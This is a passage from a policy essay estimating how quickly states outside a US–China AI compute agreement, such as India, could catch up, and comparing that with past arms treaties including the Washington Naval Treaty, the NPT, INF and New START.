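| Embargo, and a fifth of chips fail each year | 3× | Falls 20% yearly | 5.3 |
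| Ceiling doubles every year | 3× | Stays the same | 11.4 |
| Research mostly stops | 1.5× | Stays the same | 11.4 |
| Research mostly stops, with the embargo | 1.5× | Falls 20% yearly | 25 |

These figures all assume that the state can use its chips together on one training run, that it has the data and engineers, that it learns of each improvement immediately, and that nobody interferes. India's public chips are already too scattered to meet the first condition. The formula also treats better algorithms as a perfect substitute for chips. Some evidence supports this. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, gets comparable results on several benchmarks, thanks to more careful preparation of its training data. But a model can match another on several benchmarks and still be much worse at long, difficult work.

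The time a state would take also depends on how much compute it starts with. Starting with a hundredth of what it needed, it would take 4.2 years; with a tenth, it would take 2.1. A hundredth of Colossus 2 at its planned size is 14,000 H100-equivalents, and several middle powers have more than that.

Reaching the ceiling would only bring the state level with the United States and China, which would still have vastly more chips to run their models on. The state would have to go past the ceiling to break the agreement in the way its supporters fear most, by building superintelligence. If that took a hundred times as much compute as the ceiling, the state in the starting example would need another 4.2 years. Superintelligence might take much more compute than that, or much less.

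### Embargoes, rising ceilings and published research

A ban on selling new chips to outside states would be fairly easy to enforce at the factory, and a country would need many years to replace TSMC's chips. Huawei has worked on AI chips for years, yet Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

In the example, the embargo delays the state by 2.7 years compared with letting it double its compute annually. Smuggling would shorten that delay, but perhaps not by much. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, which gives China about 50% more compute than it would have from other sources alone. The same increase would shorten an outside state's delay by about four months if algorithms improved threefold a year.

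Stockpiling could do more damage. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might buy chips while they still can. Negotiating a compute treaty would take long enough for everyone to see the ban coming. A state that increased its compute tenfold before the embargo began would save 2.1 years.

A rising ceiling gives the parties more time because an outside state has to reach a higher target each year. In the table, the ceiling doubles each year, measured by the compute that today's methods would need to reach it. If it tripled each year, the state in the starting example would make no progress towards it. The parties could probably keep up that pace for a while, since the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The rising ceiling is probably one reason AI 2040's hidden project needs more than a decade to win.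 But Plan A holds its ceiling still from the mid-2030s until about 2040. A state that had a hundredth of the necessary compute when the pause began could reach the ceiling before the pause ended.

Published research helps outside states most. Epoch AI lists three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up: improve its algorithms and data faster than the leaders do, copy what the leaders discover, or use the leaders' models. Plan A's open research would make copying very easy, whereas Scher and colleagues' draft research ban would leave outside states to find their own improvements. If the ban cut the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the state would need more than eleven years.

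Access to the leaders' models also helps a state catch up. Distillation seems to have halved China's lag, which by the earlier arithmetic is equivalent to having about four times as much compute. With the same help, the state in the starting example would reach the ceiling in 2.9 years. The United States and China could refuse to serve customers in outside states, but that would deny India the access it most wants and give it another reason to build its own models.

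On these assumptions, restricting research gains more time than restricting chips. It is also much harder, because inspectors can't easily tell what a mathematician in Bengaluru is working on, whereas they can count the chips in a building.

### How long control through chips could last

*The Closing Window*, by Barnett, who works at MIRI, describes fifteen developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI, and assesses how reversible each would be. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind later. Recovering chips that have spread to unknown owners would be difficult, and undoing algorithmic progress would be almost impossible.

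He doesn't estimate how long control through compute will last. He thinks there are no clear points of no return, and that governments may recognise one only after passing it. He comes closest to giving a time limit when he says that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for "more than a few months". At the extreme, he writes, control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

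Under the halt drafted by Scher and colleagues, the largest cluster that owners could keep outside monitored facilities is sixteen H100s, which can perform about 2 × 10^23 operations in a year. California's frontier threshold is 500 times that. By a rough calculation, if algorithms improved threefold a year, a year-long training run on such a cluster could match a model at today's threshold after about 5.7 years. At sixfold it would take 3.5 years, and at sixtyfold about a year and a half. Negotiators could lower the limit on unmonitored clusters as algorithms improved, but inspectors would then have to visit many more buildings. Models at today's threshold may also be far from dangerous enough to matter.

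An outside state could skip all of this by stealing a trained model. According to Barnett, the weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. The danger would be greater under Plan A, because the parties would build models as capable as the best human experts, and a single theft could bring an outside state to that level. The state would still need many chips to run thousands of copies at once. A halt would avoid the problem if it began before anyone had trained such a model, which is one reason Barnett prefers to prevent the training.

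Barnett thinks restraint could plausibly start with an agreement between the United States and China, with each bringing in its allies. He says this would be harder if AI development spread to more countries or if more states stopped siding clearly with either power. India already sides clearly with neither. He thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few uncooperative states, unless they held so many untracked chips that monitoring became pointless.

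### Harm without a frontier model

An outside state needs no progress in AI to sabotage a data centre, so it could attack one in the agreement's first week. Barnett and Scher point out that deterrence by sabotage requires security strong enough to keep terrorists and other private groups from stealing dangerous models, but weak enough for rival states to see and disrupt each other's work. An outside state's agents could exploit the same weakness.

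The United States and China would be most likely to blame each other for a third country's attack early in the agreement, before they have shared inspectors and some experience of settling disputes. If their investigators soon agreed that a third country was responsible, the attack might even bring the two governments closer.

Harbouring is the more likely problem, because Chinese users already rent compute abroad. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress estimates that they have remote access to about one million H100-equivalents abroad this year, and will have 2.8 million by the end of 2027, out of a Chinese total of 8.8 million. That is more than five times the compute of AI 2040's hidden project, and Chinese inspectors could truthfully leave it out of a declaration of compute in China. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates don't cover this rented compute, which current American rules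 generally permit.

A party that wanted to cheat could rent a site in an outside state. Heffernan mentions accusations that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, trained partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. A similar charge under a treaty could be hard to settle if the host government had never agreed to open its data centres.

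The parties could close much of this gap by regulating the owners of the chips rather than the countries where the chips are located. Barnett recommends selling small buyers access to cloud computing in large, trackable data centres instead of selling them chips. That works as long as the data centres' owners are American or Chinese, but it works less well at a site owned by Reliance, because the Indian government would object to Washington deciding who could use it.

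Researchers are harder to monitor. Barnett suggests that governments could track leading AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work, but he admits that this would fail if the researchers moved to a country that refused to cooperate.

### Which states, and how soon

The first outside states that could threaten the agreement would be those that host computing power for others. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and the South-East Asian countries that rent computing power to Chinese companies could shelter a project that violates the agreement within a year of its start, without training any AI models themselves. The United States has a good deal of influence over these countries because they need its chips. Russia could commit sabotage just as soon, and it depends much less on American goodwill.

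The states most able to train a model near the ceiling are probably France (with European partners), South Korea and India. If an embargo began now, a state with between a tenth and a hundredth of the necessary compute would need roughly two to four years to train one, assuming that algorithms improved threefold a year. If the embargo began after the large sites in Jamnagar, France and South Korea had opened, their owners might have enough chips to reach a ceiling set at today's level almost immediately, though they would still have to hire people who knew how to use them. France and South Korea, as American allies, would find it hard to defy the United States for long, but India has more freedom to do so.

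The two-power view is therefore most plausible if the US and China act before those sites fill with chips, stop further sales, control rented compute, and keep their own models from being stolen. They would then have perhaps four years to bring in the other major states, or much longer if they could also suppress research. If Scher's sixtyfold estimate is right, they would have about one year, which may not be enough even to build the monitoring equipment.

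## What earlier arms agreements show about states left out

Four years is a short time in arms control, because countries left out of earlier agreements on warships and nuclear weapons, or included on worse terms, often took a decade or more to cause serious trouble. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave its members fleets of unequal size. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep nuclear weapons and barred every other member from having them. The INF Treaty of 1987 and New START of 2010 limited the forces of Washington and Moscow while China's grew. Only the Non-Proliferation Treaty is still in force. The other three ended for several reasons, and an excluded or resentful country was not always the main one.

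### Three tons for every five

Nine countries met in Washington in November 1921 to discuss navies and the status of China, as Nakatani recounts in *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). Only five signed the treaty on warships. According to EBSCO, it limited capital ships, the largest armoured warships, to 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Germany and Soviet Russia took no part.

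Japan could have 60 per cent of the American tonnage, but its naval planners wanted 70. They believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack them would need to be about 1.5 times the size of their own to win. The American fleet would be 1.67 times the size of Japan's at 60 per cent, but only 1.43 times at 70 per cent. The planners therefore thought the extra ten percentage points would decide whether Japan won or lost a war. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that the Japanese delegates could settle for 60, so the American side held firm.

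An unequal agreement can leave the weaker country safer than no agreement would, and Japan had good reasons to accept the Washington Naval Treaty. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, saw that the treaty would also shrink the American fleet. Without it, the much richer United States could have outbuilt Japan by far more than the treaty's ratio of five tons to three. The United States and Britain also promised not to build new fortified bases across much of the western Pacific.

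Many Japanese officers never accepted this. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace growing opposition to the Navy Ministry's policy, particularly within the Naval General Staff. The dispute peaked over the London Naval Treaty of 1930, which limited cruisers and smaller ships. The National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference* records that the cabinet decided to demand 70 per cent of the American level, but accepted 60 per cent for heavy cruisers and roughly 70 per cent overall. Nationalists accused the prime minister, Hamaguchi, of betraying the navy, and one of them shot him that November.

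Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. Its government wanted the same upper limit for everyone, and argued that new ships and aircraft had made the old limits unsafe. In a statement carried in the newspaper report *Full Security*, it complained of "our inferior ratio". In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Hull (1934) expressed regret but conceded that disarmament had to rest on voluntary agreement. Japanese delegates walked out of the next naval conference in January 1936. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders weren't alarmed, because they were confident of winning a building race.

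The ratio gave Japanese militarists a grievance, but it probably didn't decide whether Japan left. EBSCO's *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties* describes the exit as following the occupation of Manchuria in 1931 and as part of Japan's wider turn to militarism. A government set on conquering China would probably have found 70 per cent too low as well. France had to accept 33 per cent and complained about it, but still signed the next naval treaty in 1936.

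Japan joined the treaty and later withdrew, which counts against the idea that including a state is enough to keep it in an agreement. Its membership did give the other members some warning, because the treaty required two years' notice of withdrawal, which a country that had never joined would not have to give.

### India and the five nuclear states

Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1967 cut-off. Every other country that joined promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to admit inspectors. In return, they could expect help with civilian nuclear power, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

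India took part in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in Geneva but refused to sign it, calling it discriminatory. It also refused because signing would have meant permanently giving up a weapon that China, its strongest neighbour, already had. China had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964.

In 1974 India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for civilian research and that used heavy water from the United States. Seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export rules. In 1992 the group made major sales conditional on inspection of all the buyer's nuclear sites. India could not meet that condition without opening its weapons programme to inspectors.

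The embargo hurt India's power stations more than its weapons program. The United States stopped sending fuel for the reactors it had built at Tarapur, but France, China and Russia each supplied some over the following decades. India had too little uranium of its own, and by 2008 its reactors were running at about half capacity. Its scientists kept working on the bomb during the embargo, and India announced five tests in May 1998. Pakistan carried out its own tests later that month.

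The United States responded with sanctions but lifted most of them within four years. In July 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan for civilian nuclear trade. India agreed to place 14 of its 22 reactors under international inspection, keep the other eight for military or undeclared purposes, and continue its moratorium on testing. In September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group waived its rule for India, although India had neither signed the treaty nor given up its weapons.

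India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, but the group decides by consensus, and China has insisted that new members first sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India still has no vote on the rules under which it can buy reactors, which helps explain why it now demands equal status.

The waiver for India also made Pakistan less willing to accept limits. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and didn't get it. Since 2009 it has blocked negotiations in Geneva on a ban on making nuclear material for weapons, and its diplomats have cited India's special treatment as one reason.

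But the treaty survived all of this. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. France and China stayed out until 1992, and in 1995 members agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely. Most members evidently thought it worth keeping even though India had the bomb. They might have decided otherwise if a single Indian weapon could have destroyed every other country, which is roughly the danger Scher and colleagues see in superintelligence.

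### A missile ban with China outside

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles, both nuclear and conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019). Britain, France and China were still free to build missiles of the banned type, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019) reports that China went on to deploy thousands.

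Russia was the first to object to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Frank Rose, a former American assistant secretary of state, told Congress in *Statement of The Honorable Frank A. Rose* (2017) that senior Russian officials had proposed a joint withdrawal in 2005 because countries around Russia were acquiring missiles that it could not have. The United States declined. In 2007 Sergei Ivanov, recently Russia's defence minister, named India among these countries, along with North Korea, China, Pakistan, Iran and Israel (Carnegie Endowment, 2007). That October, Vladimir Putin told American officials that Russia would find it hard to stay in the treaty unless other countries joined, according to DefenceTalk's *Russia threatens to leave missile treaty* (2007).

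Rose thinks Russia probably decided at about this time to develop the banned cruise missile that the United States publicly accused it in 2014 of testing. The sequence fits the exclusion argument well, but he also gives motives unrelated to outside states. The missile would help Russia strike ports and airfields in Europe and Asia, and mobile launchers are very hard to find. In 1991 coalition aircraft flew more than 3,000 sorties against Iraq's mobile launchers and probably destroyed none. The Russian army may also have wanted a missile because the navy and air force had theirs. Rose believes the most important motive was that Russian leaders had come to reject the whole European security order of the early 1990s.

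President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, citing both Russia's violation and China's freedom to build the missiles it banned. The official explanation put Russia first, and *Statement From Secretary of Defense Mark T. Esper on the INF Treaty* (Esper, 2019) called the withdrawal a direct result of Russian violations.

A government has a reason to stay in a treaty while it gains more from its rival's restraint than it loses by restraining itself when other countries don't. Russian cheating reduced the gain for the United States, and Chinese missiles increased the loss. But both had happened by 2014, and Barack Obama stayed in the treaty, so a change of president mattered too. The size of the loss was also disputed. Some analysts told Congress's researchers that the United States could counter China with missiles on ships and aircraft, which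 the treaty allowed.

The treaty still lasted almost 32 years from its signing, which is strong evidence that a two-party agreement need not collapse quickly when others stay out. Britain and France caused it little trouble, because Britain had no land-based missiles of this kind and France scrapped its last ones in the 1990s. China caused more, because it built a great many and aimed them at places that mattered to the United States.

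By 2019 it was too late to bring China into the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Trump's officials said they would accept a similar treaty that included China, but Beijing rejected the idea, according to *United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019). Joining would have meant destroying most of its missiles. The same legal note quotes Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, about depending on a treaty that other governments could end. She said Washington and Moscow had cancelled an agreement designed for Europe, "and we are left sitting there".

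### New START and the call to include China

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

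Putin had offered to keep to New START's limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). The day before the treaty expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control was impossible without China (quoted in Kimball 2026, *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*).

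China's arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times. Measured against the New START limit for each party, that is a rise from 13 to 39 per cent, though this slightly overstates China's relative size because its figure includes warheads in storage. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030. He argued in a speech, circulated as *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, that China had used American and Russian restraint to catch up.

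This is the clearest of the four cases in which a party gave an outside state as a main reason for not renewing limits. But DiNanno also complained that the treaty left out thousands of Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and several new ones, such as a nuclear-powered torpedo. The treaty's text allowed no second extension, so its limits could only continue informally or under a new agreement. In January, Trump told *The New York Times* that he would make a deal with Russia without China. An Arms Control Association editorial, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), blames him for letting the treaty lapse without trying to negotiate a successor.

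The United States could have accepted Putin's offer and kept talking to China. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned senators that without the treaty's limits Russia might add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could. Insisting on a larger agreement therefore put an existing one at risk.

The larger agreement has proved hard to start. China's disarmament ambassador said his country would not join negotiations at this stage and that the United States and Russia had to cut their arsenals first. Russia wants any new treaty to take account of British and French weapons, according to Fakti (2026), a Bulgarian news site relaying Reuters. If China did accept a limit, it would presumably ask about India's weapons, and India would ask about Pakistan's. In November, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement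 included no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). So far the call to include China has produced talks, while the limits on the two largest arsenals are no longer in place. That supports the case for beginning a compute deal with two countries.

### Why compute would give less time

| Agreement | First serious trouble over an outside or unequal state | Years after signing |
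|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Japan gives notice that it will leave, 1934 | 12 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | India tests a nuclear device, 1974 | 6 |
| INF Treaty | Russia proposes a joint withdrawal, 2005 | 18 |
| New START | The United States fails to bring China into talks, 2020 | 10 |

Even the shortest of these periods is longer than the four years in the main catch-up calculation. Warships and missiles take years to build, and the amount of plutonium in a simple bomb has hardly changed since 1974. China took about six years to triple its nuclear arsenal, but an outside state could take only one year to triple what its existing chips can do if algorithms improve as fast as the catch-up calculation assumes. The INF Treaty's long life is therefore poor evidence that a compute agreement could ignore a capable outsider for decades.

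A suppliers' group for chips would, however, have more power over an outsider than the nuclear suppliers' group had over India. About twenty countries mine uranium, including India, whereas the best AI chips depend on a few companies such as TSMC and ASML. India could keep its weapons programme going under an embargo with its own uranium, reactors and scientists, but it has no factory that can make a leading AI chip. Chips also go out of date in a few years, while the Canadian reactor that supplied the plutonium for India's first test ran for half a century. A chip group could also start work before the outsider broke any rule.

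A US–China agreement on AI compute would depend on every important supplier complying. China sold Pakistan reactors long after joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, claiming that an earlier agreement covered them. If China becomes a large exporter of AI chips, it could make a similar exception for a friendly state.

The overlap between civilian and military AI is a bigger difficulty. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear programmes need distinctive facilities, but civilian and military AI are often the same thing, so inspectors would have to look into both economic and military secrets. In 2008 India could tell inspectors which of its reactors were civilian, and converting a civilian reactor takes time and effort, whereas a data centre can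 switch to training a forbidden model in an afternoon.

An embargo on chips would also hurt far more people than the nuclear one did. Nuclear power supplies only about 3 per cent of India's electricity, yet foreign companies pressed for access to that market before the waiver. A chip shortage would harm banks, hospitals and software companies, and Nvidia and its customers would probably ask for exceptions within months.

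Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would enforce standards, such as special hardware or watermarks, to make military AI recognisable. Companies would join to keep access to rich markets. The cartel would resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it might calm India's fears about the Chinese army. But it would do little about superintelligence, which a company could build on chips that everyone agreed were civilian.

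### Which lessons still apply

Four agreements are too few to establish a general rule, and only one of them limited something a country's economy also needed. But some of what happened depends less on the technology and should apply to chips too.

The conduct of the parties to an agreement can matter more than the absence of other states. Russia's secret missile did more to end the INF Treaty than the missiles China deployed openly, so a US–China agreement without good inspections would probably fail whatever India did. The number of states left out matters less than what each one builds and whom it worries. A compute agreement could leave out many countries as safely as the INF Treaty left out Britain, but it would have much more trouble if it left out a country with large data centres and a rival inside the agreement.

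How an outside state reacts will also depend on whether it feels safe. James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, shares Sethi's view that AI won't make a first strike on a nuclear-armed country safe. If Indian leaders believe that, they could stay outside the agreement for some time without racing, since their missiles would still deter China. Karl Mueller cautions in the same collection that governments act on their beliefs about a rival's AI, and that those beliefs may be wrong. Indian officials who couldn't see into Chinese data centres might fear that AI had made a first strike safe for China.

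Unequal terms can last if the weaker country gets something it values, as Japan did in 1922. They become dangerous when that country's politicians can present them as a permanent insult. A fixed compute ratio could be presented this way, and new algorithms would make it obsolete faster than aircraft made the naval limits obsolete. Regular reviews would help, but the 1930 London naval conference was a kind of review, and it made Japanese politics worse because the navy had committed itself to a particular number.

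States left out of an agreement are also hard to add later. China refused to join the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, when joining would have meant giving up thousands of missiles. India turned down the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it had no bomb, and got much better terms from the Nuclear Suppliers Group once it had dozens. South Africa did join the Non-Proliferation Treaty late, in 1991, after dismantling its nuclear weapons as white rule was ending. France and China joined the next year, but they could keep their weapons.

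Outsiders usually gain bargaining power by waiting, and India learned from 1974 to 2008 that it could hold out. Its nuclear waiver took more than three years to negotiate, even with an American president pushing for it. If a compute regime left India's terms until after the first signing, negotiating them could take most of the regime's four years.
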